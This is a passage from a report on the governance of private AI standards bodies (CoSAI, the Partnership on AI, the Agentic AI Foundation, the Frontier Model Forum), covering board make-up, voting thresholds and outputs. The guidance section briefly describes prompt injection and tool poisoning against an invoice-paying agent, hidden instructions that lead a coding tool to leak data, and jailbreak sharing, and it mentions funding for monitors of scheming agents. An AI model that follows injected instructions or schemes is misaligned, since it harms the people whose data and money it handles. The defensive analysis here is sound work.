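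The Frontier Model Forum does not publish a comparable list of directors. It names its executive director, Chris Meserole, but describes its operating board only as representatives of its member organisations. Unofficial wikis list supposed directors, but these names are not reliable, since the Forum has not confirmed them and a company can change its representative without announcing it. The Forum has to name its directors in its annual tax return, as large American non-profits generally do, but these returns usually become public long after the year they cover, so an outsider who wants to know who oversees the Forum today would have to ask it.

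### What different professions bring

The boards also differ in their directors' professional backgrounds. The next table classifies directors by the work they do now. For founders and general managers, whose titles don't show their profession, it uses their earlier careers.

| Background | Partnership on AI | Coalition for Secure AI | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 7 | 8 | 0 |
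| Security | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Policy, law or compliance | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Product, engineering or business | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 43 | 8 |

Several people could fit in more than one row. Walker and IBM's J.R. Rao lead security research and count as researchers; counting them under security instead would raise the Coalition's security total to 19. Jian Wang of Huawei writes technical standards, mostly for the cybersecurity of cars, and counts under security. King trained as a computer scientist but now sets DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, so she counts under policy. The Partnership's roster lists employers rather than job titles, so some of its directors are classified by their wider careers. One of them is Amazon's Rohit Prasad, who has led both research and products.

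Security staff know how attackers behave and what happens inside a company after a breach. Art Ehuan of Duke University, a former FBI agent, has advised on breaches at Target, Sony Pictures and Equifax. Guy Arazi, who runs a start-up called Pi, was on the Microsoft team that responded to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a widely used software update. Such people can judge whether a company could realistically report an incident within 24 hours while still trying to shut the attacker out. Their experience is less useful for harms that involve no attacker, such as a lending model that turns down people who would have repaid.

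Policy staff understand what regulators want and how a voluntary rule might fit with a law. Docktor has testified before legislators, and Nicholas Butts handles Microsoft's global policy on cybersecurity and AI. Nick Hamilton runs compliance and risk at OpenAI. A director with this experience may notice that a proposed checklist uses a term differently from the EU's AI Act. But corporate policy executives also work to persuade governments of their company's position, and they may find it hard to put that aside when discussing a standard.

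Researchers are best placed to judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to. For example, they would know how to check whether a model did well on a safety test because similar questions were in its training data. Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University, who leads a laboratory that studies how people can misuse AI, brings this kind of knowledge to the Coalition.

Some companies have replaced researchers with policy people on the Partnership's board. An older roster, Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Thore Graepel, who led a research group at DeepMind; and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM. Their companies' more recent directors are King, Docktor and Natasha Crampton, who oversees responsible AI at Microsoft. The change may reflect the Partnership's growing work on public policy, or the companies may now see it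 mainly as a place to discuss policy. Either way, fewer of its company directors could identify the flaws in an experiment themselves.

Most of the Agentic AI Foundation's directors are product managers or engineers. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer of the Model Context Protocol, and Brendan Irvine-Broque has worked on it at Cloudflare. They can predict which changes would break existing products and which features developers will ignore. The one lawyer, Linzy McCartney of Anthropic, specialises in intellectual property, which matters to an organisation that looks after code and trademarks from competing companies.

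None of these eight directors works mainly in security, although the protocol has known security problems. The job titles the Agentic AI Foundation lists for its technical committee do not mention security either. Engineers can know a great deal about security without having it in their titles, and the Foundation has a working group on identity and trust. Still, a board choosing between releasing a feature on time and delaying it to fix a weakness would benefit from a member who works mainly in security.

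### Delegates and personal members

A director may sit on a board in a personal capacity or as a delegate filling a seat that belongs to an employer. For instance, when the company Aim Security joined the Coalition for Secure AI, it announced that its chief executive would join the governing board. Neither the company nor its chief executive was on the November 2026 roster.

The Partnership has treated company seats the same way. Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2020) reports that Graepel took over DeepMind's seat from Mustafa Suleyman, and that Natarajan took over Amazon's from Ralf Herbrich. Natarajan, who later moved to Capital One and rejoined the board from there, now serves alongside Prasad, Amazon's current director.

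A personal member is chosen for their own knowledge or judgement. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, says that members of its AI Governance Lab's advisory committee "serve in their personal capacity", and it lists their employers only to identify them.

A delegate can often commit their employer to a plan. If Anthropic's security chief supports a plan to share information about attacks, Anthropic will probably take part, whereas a professor who supports the same plan can promise only to argue for it. But the professor can change sides during a meeting without a company's permission, while a delegate may have to consult colleagues first and may vote for a position they privately think is wrong.

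It is often unclear which kind of member someone is. Dan Lionis, a doctoral researcher at the Technical University of Munich, is on the Coalition's board alongside vice-presidents from Nvidia and Intel. The roster lists his university the same way it lists their companies, but a doctoral student is unlikely to speak for a university as an executive speaks for a firm. Zhong Wu of Shopify represents all the Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation. Some of these companies have conflicting interests, so Wu may have to vote for something Shopify dislikes.

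A simple way to tell the two roles apart is to check what happens when someone changes jobs. If the seat stays with the old employer, the person was a delegate. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela has held both kinds of seat. He was on the Partnership's board for Facebook, and later joined its SAIGE Council, an advisory group, while working at OpenAI. The council's launch announcement gave OpenAI as his affiliation, but Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* now describes him as "Ex-OpenAI", so his place there evidently did not depend on his employer.

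### Who is missing?

Workers have almost no representation on the boards. Colclough is the only director on the four rosters whose main work is advocating for them, and she runs her own organisation rather than answering to a union's members. Unions could give practical advice on standards for AI agents that take over parts of office jobs, for example on who is responsible when an employee approves an agent's mistake. United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers, is a member of the Partnership but has no seat on its board.

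People whom AI systems may treat unfairly are also mostly absent from the boards, except at the Partnership. Its directors include Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union and Turner Lee, who studies unequal access to technology. They can speak with authority about discrimination, though no community elected them. At the Coalition, the only director from civil society is Vineet Kumar, founder of the online-safety group CyberPeace. The Agentic AI Foundation includes some public-interest and government organisations, but only as non-voting Associate members. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists Consumer Reports, two American national laboratories and the US Army among them.

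Most directors come from organisations in North America or Europe. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria is the only Partnership director from an institution elsewhere. All eight companies on the Agentic AI Foundation's board are American or Canadian. The Coalition's board is somewhat broader and includes Kumar and the start-up founder Manoj Parmar from India, and Mirsky from Israel. Huawei and Lenovo also have seats, although Huawei's director works at its European research institute. No organisation based in Africa or Latin America has a seat on the board of the Coalition or the Agentic AI Foundation.

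Chinese companies sometimes lead such bodies. The LF AI & Data Foundation is another Linux Foundation group, and its *Governing Board* roster lists Zhipeng Huang of Huawei as chairperson. But a seat for a large Chinese company does little to help a hospital in Kenya that has to use the resulting standard with an unreliable internet connection.

Small AI developers are scarce too. The Coalition has many small companies on its board, but nearly all of them sell security products or services. Cohere, which is much smaller than Google or Microsoft, is the closest the Coalition has to a small developer of general-purpose models. A three-person team that adapts an open model for local schools would have different concerns, especially about how many staff hours a safety checklist takes.

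### Advice instead of votes

Partnership on AI has tried to fill some of these gaps with advisory groups. It launched the SAIGE Council on 29 October 2025 to help keep its work independent and rigorous. Five months earlier, 22 experts had met in Chicago to identify neglected research topics and advise on how the council should work. The council covers AI agents, how people interact with AI, the environment, democracy and human connection, and labour. It advises on the Partnership's strategic plan and is supposed to help produce a public roadmap of research questions and recommended actions.

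Seven of the council's 13 members work at universities, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, the psychologist Molly Crockett of Princeton and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore. Other members come from Microsoft, Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and Data Privacy Brasil. The council adds a good deal of social science, as well as members from Singapore and Brazil. It has no trade union representative, even though labour is one of its five subjects.

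Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, chairs the council. Its members therefore have direct access to the person who can act on their advice, but she also runs the meetings where they may want to criticise her plans. An outside chair could more easily insist on discussing an awkward subject. The council would also be a stronger check if it published its advice and the Partnership had to explain in writing why it rejected any of it.

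The European Steering Committee followed on 14 December 2025. Despite its name, it too is advisory. The Partnership on AI asks it for guidance on strategy, programmes and partnerships. Its agenda includes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, systems for auditing AI, and the risks of AI companions. At least seven of its 18 members work for companies, including Google DeepMind, Amazon, OpenAI, Mastercard and the main operator of IKEA stores. Others come from research and advocacy groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, Chatham House and the Future of Life Institute.

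Companies have their own reasons to join. Peter Van Dyck, a committee member and lawyer at A&O Shearman, said taking part in the Partnership lets him join the discussions that shape global AI norms, which he called "critical for advising clients on cross-border compliance and risk management". This is not improper, and a lawyer who advises many companies may know which rules they find confusing. But a member of the public who wants to influence the same norms has no clients to cover the cost of attending.

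The committee was the Partnership's first regional body, and it serves a region that already had several directors on the board. At the time, 25 of the Partnership's 140 partner organisations had their headquarters in the EU or the UK. A committee for Africa or Latin America would have added more of what the board lacked, though it might have been harder to fund and staff. The Partnership held or attended events in Kigali and Singapore in 2025, but conference visitors can't follow up at the next meeting as committee members can.

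## What does the board decide, and who writes the standards?

The directors of a private AI standards body rarely write its standards as part of their board work. Engineers, researchers and staff do most of the drafting. A board seat therefore doesn't necessarily give a company control over any of the text, and outsiders who have no vote on a standard can still write much of it.

The Linux Foundation's *Project Governance*, a guide for open-source projects, separates business decisions from technical ones. Companies pay dues to join a governing board. Individuals can earn a place on a technical committee by contributing to the work, even if their organisations are not members. The AI Alliance similarly says its boards generally stay out of everyday decisions in projects and working groups.

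The Agentic AI Foundation differs from this model because its eight Platinum members fill the technical committee. That committee screens projects that want to join the Foundation but does not edit the protocols. According to HackerNoon's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Group to Set Standards for Autonomous Systems*, the Foundation's Manik Surtani said that committees of each project's active maintainers make the technical decisions, whoever employs them. The Foundation's working groups draft proposals for the board and the technical committee. Nalley says members of every tier can take part in these groups, though Platinum and Gold members chair them.

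### Who can reject a finished text?

Partnership on AI's directors have no vote on what a project concludes. If a project recommended that companies publish more about their chatbots' failures, Amazon's director could not block the recommendation under Partnership on AI's published rules. The directors still have indirect influence, since they approve the overall research framework and could leave the subject out of the next one. The published rules don't name who has the final say on a report, but presumably the staff decide.

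The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives its sponsors more control. Its governing board approves official work products, so the companies that would have to follow a recommendation can stop CoSAI from issuing it. The board's approval shows that some of the largest AI developers have at least agreed to let a document carry their coalition's name. Approval is therefore more informative than the publication of a Partnership report, which shows only that its authors found the argument convincing.

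CoSAI's technical steering committee sits below the board and runs the workstreams, which do the drafting. CoSAI (2024), updated in October 2025, sets out the committee's rules. The board gives each workstream a scope, the committee turns that into a roadmap, and the workstream's leads carry it out. At least two committee seats must go to people from outside the sponsors, and the current maximum is four, one for each workstream.

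OASIS's general rules would let a technical committee send a sponsor's employee to the board as its expert. But CoSAI's own rules require its committee to choose someone from a non-sponsor seat, so that no organisation gets two votes on the board.

The steering committee's outside seats took months to fill. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) announced the committee on 15 October 2024. Five months later, in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, Rob van der Veer (2025) told the board of OWASP, the software security foundation, that CoSAI's board had unanimously agreed to invite OWASP to be the committee's first non-sponsor member. By then, CoSAI had launched three workstreams.

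Sponsors would have a large majority even if every outside seat were filled. OASIS Open listed eleven premier sponsors in July 2025, each entitled to a committee seat. If all eleven took their seats, two outsiders would hold 15% of the seats and four would hold 27%. Founding sponsors are entitled to seats too, so the outsiders' share could be lower. Committee members lose their vote if they and their alternate miss two meetings in a row without notice. This rule could be a problem for volunteers, although the rules excuse members in awkward time zones who tell the chairs.

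### One document's route through OASIS

For example, CoSAI's board approved the white paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) on 8 January 2026, and OASIS Open announced it on 27 January in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). The white paper has not gone through the later steps in the table because those steps apply to specifications that a project wants to turn into formal standards.

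| Step | What an outsider can do | Who can stop the text |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Suggest changes to a workstream's scope | The board, which sets up the workstreams |
| Drafting | Comment, or submit text after signing a licence agreement | The maintainers, who accept or decline changes |
| Committee vote | Vote, if the board has appointed them | Half of the committee |
| Board approval as a release | Comment during the notice period | The board |
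| Board vote on a Project Specification | Comment during the notice period | Just over a quarter of the board |
| OASIS Standard | Comment in a 60-day review, or report using the specification | Just over a quarter of the board, or OASIS members who object |

Suppose a security researcher at a hospital finds a way to trick an AI agent into sending patient records to the wrong server, and wants CoSAI's guidance to cover it. Anyone with a GitHub account can comment or report an error. To contribute text, the researcher has to sign a contributor licence agreement. By signing, they place the text under an open licence and promise not to enforce patents against people who use that contribution in an approved specification. If the researcher is contributing on the hospital's behalf, the hospital must sign too. If it refuses, OASIS requires the project to decline the contribution, so a cautious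 legal department could keep out a useful contributor.

The workstream's maintainers then decide whether to merge the paragraph into the draft. They act as editors and are supposed to follow the technical consensus of the contributors, the committee and the board. At CoSAI the workstream's leads should also serve as maintainers. The committee chooses the leads, who don't have to work for a sponsor, so an outsider can have a lot of influence over the draft. The board can remove a maintainer who fails to do the job. Nobody may delete a contribution, so if the maintainers reject the paragraph, it stays in the public repository, where people can see what CoSAI left out.

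Most drafting decisions use "lazy consensus", meaning a change goes ahead if nobody objects. People proposing major changes should allow at least seven working days for comments. This favours people whose employers pay them to watch the mailing list. A hospital researcher might return from two busy weeks on the wards to find that a section has changed.

Once the contributors agree on a text, the leads ask the technical committee and the board to review it for five days. The committee must approve it by a full majority, which in OASIS usage means more than half of all voting members, including those who do not vote. The board then holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days. A sponsor that objects can probably delay the text at this point, but CoSAI's rules also allow a majority vote, so one company cannot block it permanently.

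OASIS lets the board consult the technical committee but not delegate the approval of official releases, specifications or submissions to other standards organisations. CoSAI's practice is less clear. CoSAI (2025), a short set of principles for AI agents, records the technical committee's approval on 14 July 2025 but none by the board. Either the board approved the principles separately, or they were published without the status of an official release.

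#### The threshold for a specification

A text that other products have to implement, such as a format for recording who trained a model, could go on to become an OASIS Standard. The board first approves it as a draft and then holds an electronic ballot, open for at least seven days, to make it a Project Specification. The ballot passes if at least two-thirds of all voting members vote yes and no more than a quarter vote no, which OASIS calls a special majority.

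If each of the 43 people on CoSAI's November 2026 board roster had a vote, a specification would need 29 votes in favour, and 11 votes against would defeat it. The ten AI developers on the board would need one more vote against to block a specification, and the six directors from universities and civil society would need five more. Fifteen abstentions would also block it, because at most 28 members could then vote in favour.

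A sponsor that loses the vote can leave the board to limit its patent commitments. Companies on the board promise not to enforce patents that anyone would need to infringe to implement the project's specifications. A company that leaves within seven days of the board approving a draft escapes this promise for that draft, but it remains bound by promises covering its own contributions. A sponsor with a valuable patent therefore has a reason to read drafts closely and to leave quickly if it dislikes one.

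To go further, the project needs three statements from organisations that have successfully used the specification. One can come from an outsider, so companies and universities without a vote have some say in whether the text is ready. The board then holds another special-majority vote. If the text passes, OASIS opens a 60-day public review and then asks all its members for consent. If no member objects, the text becomes an OASIS Standard, and the project can submit it to bodies such as ISO.

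Outsiders can comment at every stage and write text at the most important one, but they have almost no power to stop a document. Sponsors have the most power at the beginning, when their board decides what CoSAI will work on, and at the end. An outsider has a good chance of changing a document's wording, but much less chance of getting CoSAI to study AI agents that discriminate against borrowers, because CoSAI deals only with cybersecurity.

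### How formal standards differ

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits standards developers in the United States but does not write standards itself. Its Essential Requirements set the minimum for how developers of any American National Standard must treat people with a stake in the result (ANSI, 2025). Developers must confirm each year that they comply, and ANSI (2026) warned that missing the deadline could put their accreditation at risk.

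These rules do not bind consortia such as CoSAI and the Agentic AI Foundation when they publish documents under their own names. The rules are still a fair basis for judging these consortia, because their basic ideas are common outside ANSI's system. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reports that most technical standards organisations have adopted policies on matters such as openness and a balance of interests.

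ANSI's first requirement is openness. Anyone with a "direct and material interest" can take part, a developer may not charge so much that it keeps people out, and voting rights can't depend on membership in an organisation. CoSAI does well on this test while a workstream is drafting, since participation is free, but fails at the board, where votes come with sponsorship. The cost for outsiders is modest. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists university sponsorship at $1,300 a year and general sponsorship for organisations with 2,000 or more employees at $31,500, and each sponsor gets one vote. But an independent researcher would still have to find a sponsoring organisation to have a say in the final decision.

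ANSI is less strict than OASIS about the size of the majority. It lets standards developers define consensus, and gives as an example a vote in which more than half the members take part and at least two-thirds of those voting approve. Under that rule, if 22 members of a group of 43 voted, 15 could pass the text, while OASIS would require 29. ANSI is also less strict on patents, since it accepts a promise to license them on reasonable terms.

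The bigger difference is in how ANSI handles objections. A developer must announce the draft publicly, try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it did and why. The developer sends unresolved objections to the voting members, who can then change their votes. In the hospital example, the researcher would get a written explanation for the missing paragraph, and the voting members would see the complaint. OASIS requires maintainers to respond to proposed changes but doesn't require them to give reasons or pass unresolved objections to the board.

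Objectors can also appeal if they think the developer ignored its own procedures. They normally start with the developer and can then go to ANSI. OASIS hears appeals from contributors whom a project has shut out of a meeting or decision. This outside check is weaker for CoSAI, because three OASIS directors also appeared on CoSAI's board roster.

#### The one-third rule

ANSI's requirements say that a standards process "should have a balance of interests". For safety-related standards, they give the historical criterion as no interest category having more than a third of the votes. For other standards, no category should have a majority. The one-third limit is often summarised as a ban, but a developer can ask ANSI to approve a different formula. If a group is out of balance, the developer has to look for more participants but does not automatically have to throw out the standard.

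A separate rule bars any interest category, company or person from dominating the process. This one is mandatory, but ANSI does not require a test for dominance unless someone with a stake in the standard complains in writing. A lopsided committee could go unchallenged if the people it leaves out never hear of it.

Developers must consider at least three categories of members: producers, users and people with a general interest. They can add others, such as labour, insurers or regulators, but may not invent categories to get around the balance requirement. Developers normally classify members by the business of the employer or sponsor they represent, and members must disclose funding that might change their classification. A professor whose work an AI company funds would therefore not automatically count as a neutral academic.

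In July 2026, the eight members of the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee came from Anthropic, Microsoft, Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Amazon Web Services. Under the safety criterion, which limits each category to a third of the seats, no category could have more than two seats, so the committee would need at least four categories.

Five of the eight companies on the committee (62.5%) develop general-purpose AI models. If companies that build or host software for agents also count as producers, Block and Cloudflare raise the share to 87.5%. Bloomberg, represented by its head of AI productivity, is the clearest user. The committee has nobody from a consumer group, a union or a university. It would fail the one-third criterion by a wide margin, and also the looser criterion for standards unrelated to safety.

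ANSI's requirements do not apply to the Foundation, so it has not violated them. The committee reviews projects and does not vote on the text of MCP, so a developer seeking ANSI approval might apply the test to a different group. But the committee decides which protocols can join the Foundation, and a hospital or bank affected by those decisions might reasonably want more than one user on it.

CoSAI would be harder to classify, because premier sponsors such as PayPal and EY both use AI systems and sell services. Its board mostly lacks people who could be harmed by an insecure system but neither buy nor sell it.

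### Is balance too slow for AI?

Consortia can reply that balanced committees take too long when developers release new models every few months. CoSAI's principles for AI agents make a version of this argument, saying that agents are advancing so rapidly that work on their security is needed before they become part of critical infrastructure. A late standard can also be expensive to follow, and developers who have already built thousands of MCP servers will be reluctant to redesign them.

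The available times are not perfectly comparable, because some are procedural minimums and others cover real projects.

| Process or document | Time |
|---|---|
| CoSAI release, from notice to board approval | About 17 to 19 days at the fastest |
| OASIS Standard, from first notice to the end of public review | At least 95 days, plus a second ballot and time to collect statements of use |
| CoSAI's principles for AI agents | Nine months after the technical committee formed |
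| CoSAI's MCP paper | Less than 14 months after MCP's release |
| ISO standard, by ISO's usual estimate | About three years |

The first figure combines OASIS's 14-day notice to contributors with CoSAI's call for consensus, and assumes that the committee finishes its review during the notice period. The second adds two notices, a seven-day ballot, and the 60-day review. The nine and 14 months are upper limits on drafting time, since neither document gives the date work on it began.

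A three-year process that started when Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 would have finished in late 2027, almost two years after the CoSAI paper came out. For a company connecting an agent to its accounts in 2026, imperfect advice was probably more useful than waiting for a better standard. Nalley gives a faster example, a shared extension for displaying interactive tools inside AI applications. Anthropic and OpenAI launched it on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the Agentic AI Foundation opened, although they built it on earlier work.

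But procedures that protect outsiders, such as public comment, account for only part of the delay in formal standards. If CoSAI had opened a 60-day public comment period on the day its board approved the MCP paper, the period would have ended on 9 March. Answering the comments might have taken another month or two, but CoSAI would still have published the paper within about a year and a half of MCP's release.

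Adding outsiders to a committee need not lengthen any deadline. A user from a hospital can vote in the same five days as an engineer from IBM. But a more varied committee may argue for longer, and CoSAI took five months to invite its first non-sponsor. Volunteers may also struggle to keep a schedule that suits full-time corporate staff, so a body that wants them to take part may have to pay for their time.

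The need for speed is a better reason to publish advice early than to let sponsors make the final decision. CoSAI could release a paper after a short review, label it provisional, and invite a more balanced group to revise it over the following months. Engineers would get help while still designing their products, and the people affected by those products could object before buyers began treating the paper as a standard.

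## What do these bodies produce, and do companies adopt it?

Private AI standards bodies produce guidance, technical specifications, benchmarks, channels for sharing confidential information, and research grants. After a board approves any of these, companies still decide whether to use it. A company can join a body without promising to follow its standards, and companies that do promise may not follow them. Membership is well documented publicly, but there is much less public evidence about what members do.

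### Guidance for securing AI agents

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes free guides for the people who protect a company's AI systems. Its catalogue, *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership*, includes a framework for responding to attacks and a paper on cryptographically signing AI models, which lets a buyer detect tampering.

In July 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) published three principles for AI agents. Its *Announcing the CoSAI Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* (2025) suggests ways to put them into practice. The invoice-paying agent from the start of this report shows what they might involve.

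The first principle is that people should govern the agent and be accountable for it. A finance manager might let it pay regular suppliers but require a person to approve any payment over $5,000. CoSAI advises against requiring human approval for every action, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. The company and the suppliers who help build the system should also agree beforehand who is responsible for what.

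The agent should also be "bounded and resilient". It would have access to invoices but not payroll, and the company would decide in advance whether a malfunctioning agent should stop or continue with a few safe functions. Its work should also be "transparent and verifiable", with logs of what it read, planned and did, and checks that the running software is the version the company approved.

This advice is sensible, but it leaves companies to choose the difficult numbers. One could set its approval threshold at $100 and another at $100,000. Both could claim to follow the first principle, and an auditor would struggle to prove either wrong.

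CoSAI's January 2026 guide to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is more specific. It groups threats into twelve categories by what has gone wrong, such as weak access control or poor logging. It also sorts them into three tiers by how closely they are tied to MCP. The last column of the table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Tier | Threats | Example | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to MCP | 7 | Tool poisoning, in which an attacker alters the description of a tool that the agent reads | The altered description tells the agent to send a copy of every invoice to the attacker |
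| Known threats that MCP changes or worsens | 8 | Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes | A fake invoice tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details |
| Conventional | 19 | Theft of login credentials | A thief uses the agent's credentials to make payments |

The tiers add up to 34 threats, though CoSAI describes the total as "almost forty". A security team can use the tiers to plan its work, since it probably has some defences against the conventional threats and can concentrate on the other 15.

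The guide then matches each category to defences. Against prompt injection, for instance, it advises developers to treat everything an MCP server returns as untrusted, including tool descriptions, and to build tools with narrow powers. A tool that looks up one supplier's balance is safer than one that runs any database command the model writes, because a manipulated model can do less with it.

Some of these threats have already occurred. CoSAI cites a flaw in the AI features of Asana's project-management software that exposed data across organisations and affected up to 1,000 companies in May 2025. In another case, researchers showed that instructions hidden in a customer-support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to reveal private database tables.

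Some of the defences are expensive. CoSAI lists running MCP software inside trusted execution environments among the things organisations "must" do. These environments are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot easily inspect. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, and an Intel employee was one of the four leads of the workstream that wrote the guide. The advice may well be right for a bank, but a small firm would need to know which defences to buy first, and the guide does not rank them by cost.

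### A technical specification for tracing media

C2PA's specification defines Content Credentials, a signed record that accompanies a photo, video or other file. The record consists of statements about the file, called assertions. One assertion might identify the AI system that generated an image, and another might list the edits made to it.

Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that supports the standard. The camera records its assertions and computes a hash of the image, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture. It combines these into a claim, signs the claim with a secret key, and attaches an X.509 certificate, the type websites use to prove their identity. The certificate provides evidence of which tool made the claim and helps reveal later tampering (LF Decentralized Trust, 2025). If an editor crops the photo in compatible software, the software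 adds a new signed record that lists the original as an "ingredient".

A newspaper reader's software can check the file in three steps. It recomputes the hash to see whether the image still matches the record, uses the certificate to check the signature, and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Approved checking software must consult this list, according to *Trust lists*, technical documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. Without the list, a forger could create a certificate in a camera maker's name and sign anything with it.

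A valid signature shows that a particular product signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. The picture can still be misleading, because a camera will sign a photo of a staged scene. Anyone can also delete the record, and the file then looks like the billions of genuine photos that never had one.

The World Privacy Forum, a research group that has criticised C2PA's design, points out that missing metadata can make people trust a file less. That could hurt a photographer who removes the metadata so that a hostile government can't identify them. In its own analysis of potential harms, C2PA accepts that the system could cause people to lose control over personal information and help others suppress speech.

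C2PA launched a conformance programme in June 2025 to check both the products that create or read Content Credentials and the authorities that issue certificates. Applicants sign a legal agreement, submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Products that pass appear on a public list.

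The programme also replaced an interim trust list that C2PA had maintained informally. C2PA planned to freeze the interim list on 1 January 2026, so that its certificates would gradually expire while files signed with them stayed valid under the old rules. Software can treat files signed under the official list differently from those signed under the interim list, which gives companies a reason to go through the new checks.

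### A benchmark for chatbots

MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how it measures the share of a system's responses that break a written safety policy. The benchmark covers twelve hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
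- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, invasion of privacy and infringement of intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice

MLCommons wrote 24,000 test prompts. Developers can use half of them for practice. MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test so that developers cannot train their models on it. A group of AI models then judges whether each response breaks the policy.

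The grade depends mostly on how a system compares with a reference built from openly available models. The last column shows the ranges if the reference broke the policy in 2% of its responses.

| Grade | Share of responses that break the policy | If the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share | 1% to 3% |
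| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Above 6% |

A relative scale helps a buyer compare products, but "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers. Version 1.0 also tested only single prompts, not long conversations in which a user gradually wears down a model's safeguards.

No system earned an Excellent grade at the launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o received Good, and OLMo, a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, received Poor. MLCommons published these grades itself, which makes them more credible than a developer's own test results. But for the same reason, they don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI used the benchmark to decide whether to release a model. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones graded.

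### Sharing information about attacks

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share confidential information about risks from advanced AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it is voluntary and covers flaws in models, including jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as a hacking group trying to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

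The channel began with the Forum's own members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose Microsoft's researchers find a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Microsoft can send the prompt to the other five so they can test their models and strengthen their safeguards before criminals discover it. The agreement limits how recipients can use the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, so a member shouldn't use a rival's warning to improve its products in other ways.

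The six companies could probably have exchanged some of this information informally. But competitors' lawyers worry about antitrust law and trade secrets, so settling those questions in advance can save days when a serious flaw appears. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. According to its *Progress Update*, it had also used the information-sharing channel to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies next. Until those companies take part, an attacker can try on their models a jailbreak that the six participating companies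 have already blocked.

The Forum believes this sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it has not published an example or a count. Good reasons exist to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they apply less to the number shared. The full agreement is also confidential, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that outsiders therefore cannot tell how the Forum will enforce it, "if at all".

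### Grants for safety research

The founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it independently at first. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over the fund.

The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached, who were to develop ways of measuring what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stated that the fund would support only research on models that companies had already deployed. This made the work easier for outsiders but excluded the models that developers use internally before release.

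The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to a second group of 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from December 2025. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors for signs of scheming in AI agents, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI.

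Some grants have produced tests that companies can use. The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems virologists encounter in the laboratory. Many of the questions include photographs or microscope images. A model that answers them well might help a novice do dangerous work. Nemesys Insights created about 1,000 prompts about bacterial threats, but it delayed publishing them while reviewers considered whether the prompts could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes both projects.

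The virology test is one of the clearer cases of a company using a standards body's work on a product. Anthropic used it in the safety testing of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Government researchers can also run the test on any model they can access, so it is useful even if some companies don't adopt it.

The Forum has also paid for research outside the fund. In June 2025 it announced a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step biology procedure, and the study would compare those using a leading AI model with a control group that had only the internet. Independent biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to publish them.

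### Do platforms preserve and show C2PA data?

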